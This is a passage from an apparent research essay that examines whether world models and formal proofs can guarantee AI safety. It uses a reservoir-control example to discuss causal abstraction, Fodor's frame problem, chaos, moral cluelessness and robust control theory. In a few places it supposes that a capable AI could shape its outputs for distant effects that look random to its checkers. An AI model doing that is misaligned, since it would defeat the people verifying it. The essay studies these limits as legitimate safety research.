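If the engineers can justify a limit on that difference, they don't need to model it. With a total of $x$ and a difference of $d$, the fuller basin holds $(x+|d|)/2$. If the difference never exceeds 10, keeping the total at or below 90 ensures that neither basin holds more than 50. A controller that opens the gate fully at 89 instead of 95 can keep the total in that range, provided it starts there. The engineers would then lose a tenth of the storage instead of half. But the limit of 10 is a claim about the channel, and debris could make it false.

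Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to describe the world in enough detail to express the safety specifications of interest. But this rules out the total-only model only if "neither basin overflows" is already one of those specifications.

### The finer model has a boundary too

Abstraction can justify dropping detail from an existing model, but it can't show what that model lacks. For example, a fine model could follow every molecule of water in the reservoir but assume that the gate is free of debris. The original reservoir model could be a sound abstraction of this fine model, and debris would still cause an overflow.

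The causal criteria led to the same regress. Exact transformations can be chained, so a modeller can simplify in stages without losing exactness, but somebody has to accept the first model without proof that it exactly represents a finer one. Rubenstein and colleagues write that "it's turtles all the way down" and that no model is the correct one. Dalrymple and colleagues' most ambitious option would start the chain from the laws of physics.

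*Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) gives an algorithm that takes an incomplete list of coarse variables and finds every minimal set of additions that would make the list causally sufficient. For linear models, this almost automates the choice of boundary. But the algorithm needs the causal graph of the fine variables. If that graph omits the storm that causes both high inflow and blocked gates, the algorithm can't identify the storm as a missing variable.

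Other researchers want to find the coarse variables without an expert proposing them. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) learn a coarse causal model directly from fine measurements, under assumptions about the fine causal graph's structure. Their method could find a summary that no engineer would have thought of, but someone still has to choose what to measure.

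An abstraction is easier to justify when the fine system is a computer program. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that the low-level model of a neural network is perfectly known. Researchers could therefore hope to certify a simple description of the network that controls a gate, even though they have no exact low-level model of the river.

Even with full access to the fine system, a modeller can easily accept a bad summary of it. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty metrics for scoring a coarse explanation. They took ten simulated systems with agreed explanations and altered the systems or the explanations so that the two no longer matched. Metrics that only compare behaviour can miss such a mismatch, because different mechanisms can produce the same observations. Only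 causal metrics reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones, and only when they also tested the variables that the explanation had left out. Méloux and colleagues write that calling these variables irrelevant is "a strong empirical claim", and that most existing methods accept it from the modeller without testing it.

Their own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error, intervenes on the omitted variables and measures how much the two routes then disagree. It passed every test, and its estimate can settle after as few as 30 sampled interventions. That is encouraging for typical errors but not for rare ones. If one intervention in a hundred exposes a flaw, 30 random interventions will miss it about 74 percent of the time. The method also needs a list of the omitted variables, which is available for a simulation but not for a real dam.

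## Can relevance be bounded in advance?

Nobody can list everything that a model of a real dam leaves out, but nobody would need to if we had a rule for telling in advance which kinds of fact could matter. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that no such rule exists for the facts that bear on a belief. Fodor was writing about the human mind, but if his argument also applies to safety proofs, any boundary drawn in advance may exclude something important.

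### Fodor's argument

Fodor's subject was *belief fixation*, the process of settling what to believe. Fodor thought it had two properties:

- It is *isotropic*, which means that any belief may turn out to bear on any other.
- It is *Quinean*, which means that how well the evidence supports a belief depends on the whole system of beliefs, for instance on which overall account is simplest.

To illustrate isotropy, suppose an engineer wants to know whether the reservoir's gate will always pass at least 2 an hour. Even the bankruptcy of a sawmill upstream matters a lot if the mill keeps logs by the river and nobody will now secure them before the next flood, because the logs could block the gate. An engineer who had decided beforehand to consider only gates, motors and rainfall would have ignored the bankruptcy.

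The second property is named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued in the 1950s that we test beliefs against experience together, not one at a time. If a prediction fails, we can conclude only that at least one of the beliefs behind it is false. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. They kept Newton's theory, inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they inferred another unseen planet, but there wasn't one. Einstein's new theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Astronomers couldn't tell from the deviations alone whether their model lacked a variable, as it did for Uranus, or had the wrong equations, as it did for Mercury.

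Fodor's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The confirmation of scientific hypotheses is isotropic and Quinean.
2. Ordinary belief fixation resembles scientific confirmation in both respects.
3. So ordinary belief fixation is isotropic and Quinean too.
4. A process that can consult only a fixed subset of beliefs is neither.
5. So no fixed subset of beliefs is safe to consult alone.

Fodor also concluded that cognitive science had no idea how to explain such thinking as computation.

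The second premise is only an analogy. In *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary on the book, the psychologist John Morton wrote that Fodor believed in "the integrity of his own belief system" and that he could not believe the same of his own. Most people's beliefs may be much less connected than a science. But this doesn't help a safety engineer much, because justifying a safety claim is a case of scientific confirmation, so the first and fourth premises apply to it directly.

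### Three robots and a refrigerator

Fodor linked the argument to the *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described in 1969. A logical description of an action has to cover what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Moving a cup doesn't alter its colour, but ordinary logic can't derive that unless somebody writes it down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a description with $M$ actions and $N$ properties needs almost $MN$ statements about what stays the same, so 20 actions and 50 properties would need nearly a thousand.

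Logicians more or less solved the technical version of the frame problem in the 1990s. They assumed that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary, which is related to the closed-world assumption. The philosophical version is how anyone could know that they have found all such evidence. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

*Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984) illustrates the frame problem with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew the bomb was there but hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon would bring it along.

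The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their third robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

A relevance test for world models could fail the way R2D1 did. If engineers have to apply the test to each omitted variable in turn, they may as well include the variables. Engineers do have more time than the robots, since they can finish a proof before anyone switches the system on. But they may lack relevant facts that the robots already have. R1 knew where the bomb was, whereas the reservoir's engineers had never heard of the campsite.

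A robot that has the facts must also pick out the relevant ones. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It would know that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997, and that the room will contain no live elephants with probability 0.999996. It would still have to work out that the first fact is the one that matters. Dennett writes that "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless it can find the right knowledge at the right time.

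In a 1987 essay, Fodor questioned the default assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Switching on the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so the assumption fails. Logicians can describe this effect in a single line, so the difficulty isn't notation. The assumption works only for a suitable choice of properties, and Fodor asked what principle excludes fridgeons.

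The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something *grue* if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". In both cases, the reasoning depends on a choice of vocabulary that it can't justify, and the choice of a world model's variables is a choice of this kind.

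### How people manage anyway

One reply to Fodor is that people get by with fallible shortcuts. Many AI programs use what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating only the facts an action obviously changes. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard updates the cup's location but doesn't check whether the cup held a spoon. Dennett suggests that people rarely paint themselves into corners because they remember stories about fools who did, and because they check their progress as they go.

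The sleeping dog strategy explains how people can act sensibly without considering everything. Fodor objected that it doesn't explain where to draw the shortcut's boundary, which was the original question. His objection seems right, and it matters more for a safety proof than for daily life. Someone who gets a piano stuck on the stairs can back up and try again, but people want proofs mainly for cases where a mistake would do too much harm for them to learn by trial and error. The strategy would have omitted the campsite just as it omits the spoon.

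Another reply, from *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, is that Fodor relies on a standard of rationality that nobody could meet, and that we should replace it with one that people can meet, at least in principle. This is a good reason not to blame an engineer who considered everything a competent person would, but the dam could still overflow because of something the engineer reasonably left out.

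Other critics argue that minds can do what Fodor thought mysterious. Peter Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, proposes building flexible human thought from specialised parts, each doing a manageable amount of computation. Schaefer (2011), in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism*, argues that animals without language already overcome a similar problem of updating. If so, the problem can't be unmanageable in general. But animals can fail badly when their surroundings change in ways their routines don't fit. Dennett similarly complains that AI systems that rely on stereotyped situations do well while the world matches the stereotype, but otherwise behave like insects trapped by their instincts.

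Shanahan and Baars (2005) give the most detailed reply in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*. They accept that any belief might be relevant, but deny that this makes the search for relevant beliefs infeasible. With a well-organised index, search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, so finding one belief among a billion takes about 30 comparisons.

They also think Dennett's robots are misleading, because each robot works through its list one item at a time. In a *global workspace*, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete to broadcast their information to all the others, which may then respond with information of their own. When someone looks at an inkblot, a process that constantly checks for elephants responds if it detects one, so the person doesn't have to consider in turn whether the blot is a face, a butterfly or an elephant.

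Analogy is a hard test of whether relevance can be bounded in advance, because it connects subjects that seemed unrelated. Shanahan and Baars examine several computer models of analogy. One compares the current situation with every memory at once, using a filter that needs little computation, and then examines the few best candidates closely. With enough parallel hardware, its search takes no longer when there are more memories. Shanahan and Baars concede that another model fits their argument less well, because the computation it needs in the worst case grows with the square of the number of memories.

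A design review at the dam could work like a global workspace. Someone announces that a storm is coming, and the mechanic, who has never thought about weather models, remembers that storms bring debris. This is a realistic way to find omitted causes, and much better than asking one engineer to go through a list. But it finds only what some participant is prepared to recognise, so the campsite won't come up if nobody at the review knows the valley.

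Shanahan and Baars also set aside a difficulty that matters for safety. A relevant conclusion may follow from several beliefs, none of which looks relevant. They treat this as a separate question, since people often miss such conclusions too. That is reasonable for a theory of human thought, but R1 was blown up because it missed a conclusion of this kind. An index also helps with isotropy more than with the Quinean property. It can retrieve individual beliefs, but judging which overall account is simplest requires comparing whole systems of belief.

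Relevance can be open-ended and still manageable. Fodor's critics have a good case that minds and machines can usually find what matters. But a safety proof would need a guarantee that nothing important has been left out of the model, and none of their replies provides one.

### Evidence and influence

Fodor's argument concerns *evidential relevance*. One fact is evidentially relevant to another if learning the first should change our confidence in the second. A safety boundary depends on *causal relevance*, where changing one thing would change the other. Suppose a flood in 1700 left a mark on a church wall. The mark is evidence of how high the inflow can get, but scrubbing it off wouldn't affect the river. An engineer should consider the mark when setting the limit on inflow, but can leave it out of the world model.

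Anything might be evidence for anything else, but it doesn't follow that anything can influence anything else. Physical influence takes time to travel and requires energy, and barriers can block it. Fridgeons are not a counterexample to this. A particle in a distant galaxy becomes a fridgeon as soon as the fridge turns on, but nothing has reached the particle or changed its behavior.

| Physical limit | What it excludes at the reservoir | What someone still has to establish |
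|---|---|---|
| Distance and time | If floodwater travels at 3 metres a second, water more than 11 kilometres upstream can't arrive within the hour | The speed of the fastest possible flood |
| Energy | A drifting branch can't crack the dam | That no small push can release stored energy, as when a signal starts the gate's motor |
| Isolation | Water in a neighbouring lake can't enter | That the ground between them doesn't leak |

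These physical limits cover causes that nobody has thought of. They also apply to effects, which helps an engineer find ones that the model omits. Water runs downhill, so everything that a release can flood directly lies in the valley below. The causal criteria allowed a modeller to drop the campsite, but an engineer who has never heard of it can find it by searching the valley.

A limit for one kind of influence may not hold for another. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres from Earth, far beyond the range of any missile in 1960, but a radar signal gets there and back in less than three seconds. This is how the moon could set off the warning system at Thule. A boundary based on missile range would have excluded the moon.

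Physical limits also protect only specifications about physical conditions. Suppose the owner requires the dam to be the safest in the region. A safer dam in the next valley could make that false without affecting the reservoir. "Safest in the region" and "in compliance with the law" are both like "fridgeon" in this respect.

### Choosing the causal model

The distinction between evidence and influence only partly avoids Fodor's argument, because somebody still has to decide which causal model to believe. Henne's *Framed and framing inquiry* distinguishes inquiries that take a set of concepts for granted from inquiries that create or revise one. A verifier takes the model's concepts for granted, but choosing the variables and the channels between them is the second kind of inquiry, and evidence about that choice can come from anywhere. A geologist's paper on limestone or a farmer's story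 about a spring could undermine the claim that water enters the reservoir only from the river. Physics therefore doesn't supply the general criterion for selecting small worlds that Savage couldn't formulate.

It does improve the engineer's position in two ways. First, isotropy affects how confident the engineer should be in a limit, but not whether the limit is true. If the gate can in fact always pass 2, and the other premises hold, the level stays within its limits whatever evidence the engineer overlooked.

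Holism can support a boundary as well as threaten it. Almost everything we know about matter supports the law that water doesn't appear from nowhere, and giving up that law would mean revising beliefs in nearly every science. Only a survey supports the claim that no water seeps through the hillside. An engineer should therefore base as much of the boundary as possible on general laws, and spend the available time looking for evidence against the remaining local claims.

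This works less well when a causal path runs through somebody's reasoning. Suppose the operator of the upstream dam hears a rumour that the dam is cracking and opens its gate fully. The rumour needs almost no energy and could have started anywhere in the world. The operator acts on evidence, and anything might count as evidence, so anything might affect the inflow to the lower reservoir. An AI system that answers questions affects the world largely through what its readers come to believe, so distance and walls do little to limit its effects.

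Engineers can restore the boundary at the dam by limiting what the operator can do. If the upstream gate is too small to pass more than 1.5 an hour even when fully open, its release stays within that limit whatever the operator believes. It is much harder to find such a limit for a system that advises millions of people, because those people together control most of the equipment that would need limiting.

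## Do small outputs have bounded long-run effects?

An upstream gate that can pass only 1.5 an hour limits how much water a rumour can cause to be released, but it doesn't limit the later effects of that water. Someone who finds the ford flooded may take another road home, then meet and marry a stranger, and a century later different people will live in the valley. If the consequences of every output keep growing like this, any model with a boundary leaves out most of what a system does. This worry is based on chaos theory, which supports less of it than people often assume.

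### Errors that double

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied three equations that describe a fluid heated from below. The equations contain no randomness, yet two almost identical starting states eventually lead to very different ones, a property called *sensitive dependence* on initial conditions. Lorenz argued more generally that a bounded system that never settles into repetition must magnify small differences. A bounded system must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before, and if small differences stayed small, it would then repeat its past almost exactly.

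To show how fast they grow, Lorenz used a simpler rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

$$x_{n+1}=\begin{cases}2x_n & \text{if } x_n<\tfrac12\\ 2-2x_n & \text{if } x_n>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of one part in a million of the weather's normal range, and the error doubles every two days. Twenty doublings multiply it by $2^{20}$, or about 1.05 million, so after about forty days the error is as large as the range itself. From then on, the forecast is no better than a guess. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would delay this by only ten doublings, or about twenty days.

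In 1969 Lorenz argued that better instruments may achieve even less than this. Errors about small eddies grow much faster than errors about large weather systems, and then spread to the large systems. Each improvement in measuring smaller eddies therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first adds eight days and each later one adds half as much as the last, an endless series of improvements adds only sixteen days. In *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975), he put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at a few weeks.

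*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) disputes the usual two-week limit on weather prediction. Its method adjusts the starting conditions of forecasts for past weather, and some of these forecasts stay accurate for at least 33 days. This shows that good enough starting conditions exist, but a forecaster would have to find them before the weather happened. Even 33 days is also far shorter than the decades a dam has to last.

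### What chaos does and doesn't imply

People sometimes conclude from sensitive dependence that no model can tell us anything about the distant future. This runs together three claims:

- Nobody can predict the exact state of the system far ahead.
- Nobody can predict its long-run statistics.
- A small action can make an unlimited difference.

Chaos only rules out exact long-range prediction. Under Lorenz's doubling rule, an error of one in a million makes a forecast useless after about twenty steps. But the sequence's long-run statistics are easy to predict, because from almost every starting value it spends a tenth of its steps above 0.9. Any two sequences also stay within 1 of each other, wherever they start.

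Weather and climate differ in the same way. Nobody can forecast next year's rain day by day, but we can be confident that winter will be colder than summer. Lorenz distinguished predicting the sequence of weather from predicting how its statistics would respond to a change such as doubled carbon dioxide. He also suggested that tiny disturbances may change the sequence of tornadoes without changing how often they occur.

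Chaos doesn't guarantee stable statistics either. Lorenz called a system *intransitive* if it has more than one possible long-run climate, and which one occurs may depend on chance. Some very simple climate models have two steady states, one of which resembles an ice age. In such a system, a small push at the right moment could change the statistics permanently. An engineer who relies on flood frequencies therefore has to argue that the river has only one regime, or account for every regime it could have.

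In the systems Lorenz studied, friction and heat loss outpace the heating once the motion is strong enough, so every history ends up within the same bounds. This limits how far two histories can diverge. The limit is useful for safety only if every outcome within those bounds is acceptable, and they may be wide enough to include hurricanes.

The reservoir proof meets this standard without any forecast, because it covers every sequence of inflows between 0 and 2. A butterfly might determine whether a storm arrives on Tuesday, but such chaos matters to the proof only if the inflow can leave that range.

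Even if an action's effect on harm is bounded in each year, its total effect over all time can be unlimited. For example, an action that changes each year's harm by at most 1 could change the total over a thousand years by 1,000. Philosophers have debated this problem because some ethical theories judge actions by such totals.

### Cluelessness

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. In his story, which Shiller retells in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, a bandit named Richard spares a pregnant woman, Angie, a century before Christ, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

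Lenman argues that many acts affect who is born, and those people affect who else is born. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out the argument in steps. The consequences we can foresee are "a drop in the ocean" of the actual ones. If rightness depends on actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether an act is right, and we can't even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. But we can tell that he did, so consequentialism is false.

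Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts much of this. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children they conceive, so the effects don't fade over time. The good and bad effects won't actually cancel out either. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract 1, the total will typically be about 80 in either direction, which is much larger than a foreseeable benefit of 1.

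According to Greaves, the long-run effects do cancel in expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. We should give the two stories the same probability, so they make no difference to the choice. Greaves calls this case *simple cluelessness*.

The answer relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle gives inconsistent probabilities. If we know nothing about a book's colour, red has a probability of one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but a quarter when they are red, blue, green and yellow. Greaves thinks that some restricted version must be true, though nobody has fully formulated it. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, argues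 that practical reasoning needs the principle even though we can't defend it independently.

*Complex cluelessness* arises when there are asymmetric reasons on both sides. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes malaria bednets. Saving children also affects the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad, so assigning the two equal probabilities would be arbitrary.

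A dam could raise the same difficulty if it makes people feel safe enough to build houses on the old floodplain. Suppose the houses are worth 10, but a flood too large for the dam would cost an extra 1,000. If experts put the probability of such a flood anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent, the expected effect of the new houses ranges from a gain of 9 to a loss of 20.

Greaves explores representing such disagreement with a credal set, which is a set of probability functions. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines deep uncertainty with the *maximality rule*, which permits an option unless some alternative is better under every probability function in the set. In the floodplain case, the rule permits either allowing the houses or banning them. Mogensen argues that this reasoning is in tension with many priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited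 resources.

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones, so the rule's result can depend on an arbitrary cutoff. In the floodplain example, if the highest plausible flood risk is 0.9 percent, the houses are worth allowing under every probability in the set, but if it is 1.1 percent, they aren't worth allowing under some of them. A verifier that uses a credal set has the same problem, so somebody has to justify where the set ends as well as the choice of variables.

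### Which distant effects can a model leave out?

Shiller argues that if genuinely random events are common, most acts soon stop affecting the probabilities of broad outcomes such as war or democracy. In one illustration, he uses two coins, one that lands heads 98 percent of the time and one that lands tails 98 percent of the time. We toss one coin until it lands against its bias, then switch to the other, and so on. If we start with the heads coin, the tenth toss lands heads about 83 percent of the time, but the hundredth does only about 51 percent of the time, so the choice of first coin hardly matters by then.

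This supports leaving marriages and births out of the dam's world model. But the first coin's influence fades only because later tosses can reverse it, and drownings and extinctions can't be reversed. Shiller accepts that some special acts have lasting effects, and a safety engineer is mainly worried about those.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, draws a more practical distinction between sensitive and insensitive causes. A *sensitive* cause produces its effect only if many other details are exactly right, as when a delay on the road leads to a particular child's birth. An *insensitive* cause, such as smoking, produces its effect under many conditions. Simple cluelessness usually involves sensitive causes, and complex cluelessness usually involves insensitive ones, although Friederich gives an artificial exception in which a traveller has no idea which of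 two roads leads to the harbour.

Insensitive causes leave patterns that people can study. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined four ways bednets might do harm, including by breeding insecticide-resistant mosquitoes, and concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. An engineer can likewise study whether dams encourage building on floodplains, and should include that effect in the model.

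But insensitive causes can be hard to weigh against each other. Research on reflecting sunlight away from Earth might lead to a cooler planet, or it might weaken efforts to cut emissions. Friederich thinks efforts to reduce risks to humanity's survival usually involve conflicting possibilities like these.

Other philosophers disagree about how much of the problem remains. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness worse than Greaves believes. An essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that invisible stakes, however high, don't undermine ordinary judgments of expected value.

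Symmetry is also harder to assume for AI, because it depends on what the agent knows. In Lenman's story, Richard has no idea who Angie's descendants will be. Under Lorenz's doubling rule, someone who knew the current value precisely could steer the sequence twenty steps ahead with a change of about one in a million. If a capable system could choose its outputs for their distant effects, those effects would no longer be random, even if they looked random to the people checking it.

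### Three replies to the objection from chaos

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model. One is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. For instance, if the model might be wrong at each step, the guarantee weakens as the steps add up. This is a good answer for weather, because forecasters know roughly how fast their errors grow. It doesn't help with debris that nobody has thought of, because nobody knows how uncertain to be about it. Including uncertainty can also leave a guarantee too weak to use.

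They also argue that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. They reason that a world predictable enough for such plans to work is also predictable enough to model.

A system that can't predict far ahead can still succeed by correcting its course. Suppose a deviation doubles every hour. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.01 will be off by more than 10,000 after twenty hours. A controller that measures the deviation to within 0.01 each hour and cancels what it measures will keep it within 0.02.

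A planner also needs to find only one route to success, so its model can be too incomplete for a safety proof, which has to cover every route to harm. Even if the AI has an accurate model, people may not be able to extract it. Richens and colleagues' method for doing so gives weak guarantees about rare events. Finally, accidents like the flooded campsite require no planning ability.

The argument does support a weaker conclusion. A plan that works reliably has to use causes that hold under many conditions, or correct itself along the way. People can study such causes, and verifiers can prove properties of feedback without long-range forecasts, as the reservoir example shows.

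The remaining reply is that the objection applies to every safety strategy, since all of them rely on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Like Greco's defence of Bayesian decision theory, this doesn't show that a given model is good enough. Strategies also differ in how much they assume. A proof that depends on next month's rainfall assumes far more than one that depends on an upper limit for inflow. And a model makes explicit only the beliefs somebody put into it, and nobody included the gate's capacity.

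### Specifications that survive

Dalrymple and colleagues mention the goal that an AI system never takes an action that leads to harm to a human. If the goal covers all consequences for all time, almost any action violates it, because the action changes who is born and some of those people will hurt others. Friederich notes a related "paralysis argument" by Mogensen and William MacAskill that a duty not to cause significant harm would forbid us to do anything.

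One way to bound the effects is to count fewer of them as consequences. The MIT notes point out that we often treat coincidence or someone else's voluntary act as breaking a causal chain. That would exclude the distant descendants, but it would also excuse a system that persuaded the upstream operator to open the gate.

Limiting what the specification measures is safer. Dalrymple and colleagues already require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing. This rules out open-ended totals, such as the welfare of everyone who will ever live in the valley. Three kinds of specification can remain usable when the dynamics are chaotic.

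A specification with a *finite horizon* limits how far errors can grow. If an error of one in a million doubles every two days, it is only 32 in a million after ten days. But a controller could prevent flooding downstream for ten days by filling the reservoir, and then have to flood the valley on the eleventh. So the specification should also require that the period end with the reservoir at a level from which the next ten days can safely begin.

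A specification that keeps a physical quantity within bounds, such as the reservoir's limits of 0 and 100, can hold indefinitely as long as the proof covers every disturbance that can occur. The premises may still become false, since a warmer climate could push the inflow above 2.

A specification can also limit a probability, such as the chance of an overflow in a year. This doesn't require predicting which year an overflow will happen, but either the statistics have to stay stable or the model has to cover how they might change. The chance of an overflow also grows with the length of the period. If it is one in a thousand each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one overflow in a thousand years is about 63 percent.

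## How does control theory guard against dynamics nobody modelled?

A controller that measures the reservoir's level can hold it steady without a rainfall forecast. But because the controller reacts to the results of its own earlier actions, a small error in the model of the gate can compound. Control engineers can guard against such errors with a test that doesn't require them to know what their model has left out.

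### Feedback and gain

*Feedback* means that a system's output affects its later input. If the level is too high, the controller increases the release, which lowers the level it measures next. If the controller reacts too strongly or too late, each correction overshoots and the swings in the level can grow. Roughly, a loop is *stable* if limited disturbances cause only limited swings.

The *gain* of a part of the loop is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. Lecture slides from Lund University use this definition for anything from a constant to a nonlinear system. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, proved that a loop stays bounded if the gain around it is less than one. This is the *small-gain theorem*. In the version given by Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007), a loop of two stable parts is stable if the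 product of their gains is less than one.

To see why, let $D$ be the size of an outside disturbance and $E$ the size of the signal that enters the first part. That signal consists of the disturbance plus whatever comes back after passing through both parts. If their gains are $g_1$ and $g_2$, then

$$E \le D + g_1 g_2 E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E \le \frac{D}{1-g_1 g_2}$$

when $g_1 g_2 < 1$. With gains of 2 and 0.4, for example, the signal is at most five times the size of the disturbance. (The full proof measures both sizes only up to a chosen moment, so that it doesn't assume in advance that $E$ is finite.) The argument uses nothing about the two parts except their gains.

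### A test for omitted dynamics

Engineers can treat everything the model leaves out as one more part of the feedback loop, with unknown behaviour but limited gain. They usually set a separate limit for each frequency, because models tend to be accurate for slow changes and poor for rapid ones.

Let $P$ be the modelled system's response at frequency $\omega$, and let $W$ be the largest relative error that the engineer allows for at that frequency. The real response is then

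$$P_{\text{real}} = P\,(1+\Delta W), \qquad |\Delta|\le 1,$$

where $\Delta$ is unknown. Let $L$ be the response of the controller and the model in sequence. The closed-loop response, which describes how strongly the controlled level follows an oscillating target, is $T = L/(1+L)$.

Imagine that the omitted part grows gradually from nothing to its full strength. Before the loop becomes unstable, it must reach a point where it can sustain an oscillation without any outside push. At that point, $1+(1+\Delta W)L$ is zero at some frequency. But

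$$1+(1+\Delta W)L = (1+L)(1+\Delta W T).$$

The first factor on the right isn't zero, because the loop is stable in the model. The second can't be zero if $WT$ is smaller than one in size. So the real loop is stable if

$$|W(\omega)\,T(\omega)| < 1 \quad\text{at every frequency.}$$

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese show in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that such a test is exact for the whole set of possible errors. If it fails, some omitted part of the permitted size would make the loop unstable. They also note that the set includes systems of any complexity, so the omitted part may contain any number of variables. The omitted part must also be stable, so the model has to include anything that would grow without bound if the controller didn't act on it.

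### A gate that responds late

Suppose a new controller adjusts the reservoir's gate continuously to hold the level at a target. When the level is $x$ above the target, the controller releases $kx$ per hour more than the average inflow. If the gate responds at once and stays clear of its limits, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -kx.$$

The deviation shrinks for every positive $k$, and a larger $k$ makes it shrink faster. An engineer who trusted this model would choose the largest $k$ available.

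In reality the gate responds $d$ hours late, which the model omits. A delay shifts an oscillation in time, and the resulting relative error is at most $\omega d$, so the engineer can set $W=\omega d$. The closed-loop response has size $k/\sqrt{\omega^2+k^2}$, which gives

$$|WT| = kd\,\frac{\omega}{\sqrt{\omega^2+k^2}} < kd.$$

The test therefore guarantees stability for $k$ below $1/d$. With a delay of half an hour, that means $k$ below 2.

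The true limit on $k$ is higher. With the delay, the equation becomes $dx/dt=-k\,x(t-d)$. At the edge of instability, the level follows a sine wave of constant size. This requires the delay to be a quarter of a cycle and $k$ to equal the wave's angular frequency $\omega$, so the limit is $k=\pi/(2d)$, or about 3.14 per hour for a half-hour delay.

### What conservatism costs

Controllers with $k$ between 2 and 3.14 fail the test even though they would work with this delay. Part of the gap comes from the simple formula for $W$. Using the exact size of the delay's error instead raises the guaranteed limit to about 2.95. The rest of the gap remains because the test uses only the error's size, not its timing.

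The lower limit does protect against other omissions. Suppose $k$ is 2.5 and the gate has no pure delay but overshoots. When the controller commands swings with a period of about 94 minutes, the gate amplifies them by 60 percent and lags by a quarter of a cycle. This error is within the bound $\omega d$, and it would keep the level swinging forever.

Forbidding those settings loses little in this example, because they aren't very useful. The swings take about an hour to halve with $k=2$ but more than ten hours with $k=3$.

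The loss of performance can be much larger. Dahleh and colleagues describe a motor that turns a flexible beam. Their first controller performs excellently on a model that treats the beam as rigid, but poorly in practice, because it moves the beam fast enough to make it vibrate. They then keep the rigid model, cover the vibration with $W$, and choose a controller that passes the test. In the rigid model, the new controller responds a thousand times more slowly than the first. Slowing the first controller about fortyfold would have been enough to pass, but even that is a lot of speed to lose by ignoring what the engineers know about the vibration. It is better to model what one understands and use the bound for the rest.

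### Optimal for the model

By the 1970s, engineers could calculate the best controller for a linear model with random disturbances and a quadratic penalty on deviations and control effort, a method called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. If the controller can measure every state variable directly, the optimal design is also robust, and tolerates an actuator half as strong as the model assumes. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that the design has no guaranteed margin for modelling errors when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

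Doyle's counterexample has two state variables and an actuator that is $m$ times as strong as the model assumes. Stability requires

$$m < 1+\frac{1}{ab}, \qquad a=2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad b=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma},$$

where $q$ is the penalty on deviations and $\sigma$ is the strength of the disturbances. If both are 60, then $a$ and $b$ are 10, and an actuator slightly more than 1 percent too strong makes the system unstable. Larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ make the margin as small as one likes.

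The controller is still optimal for its model. But the calculation does not reward tolerance of errors in the model, so an optimiser will give up that tolerance for a slight gain in performance. The same can happen when an AI system searches for the best policy in a fixed world model, unless the specification requires a margin for model error.

### Adaptive controllers that drift

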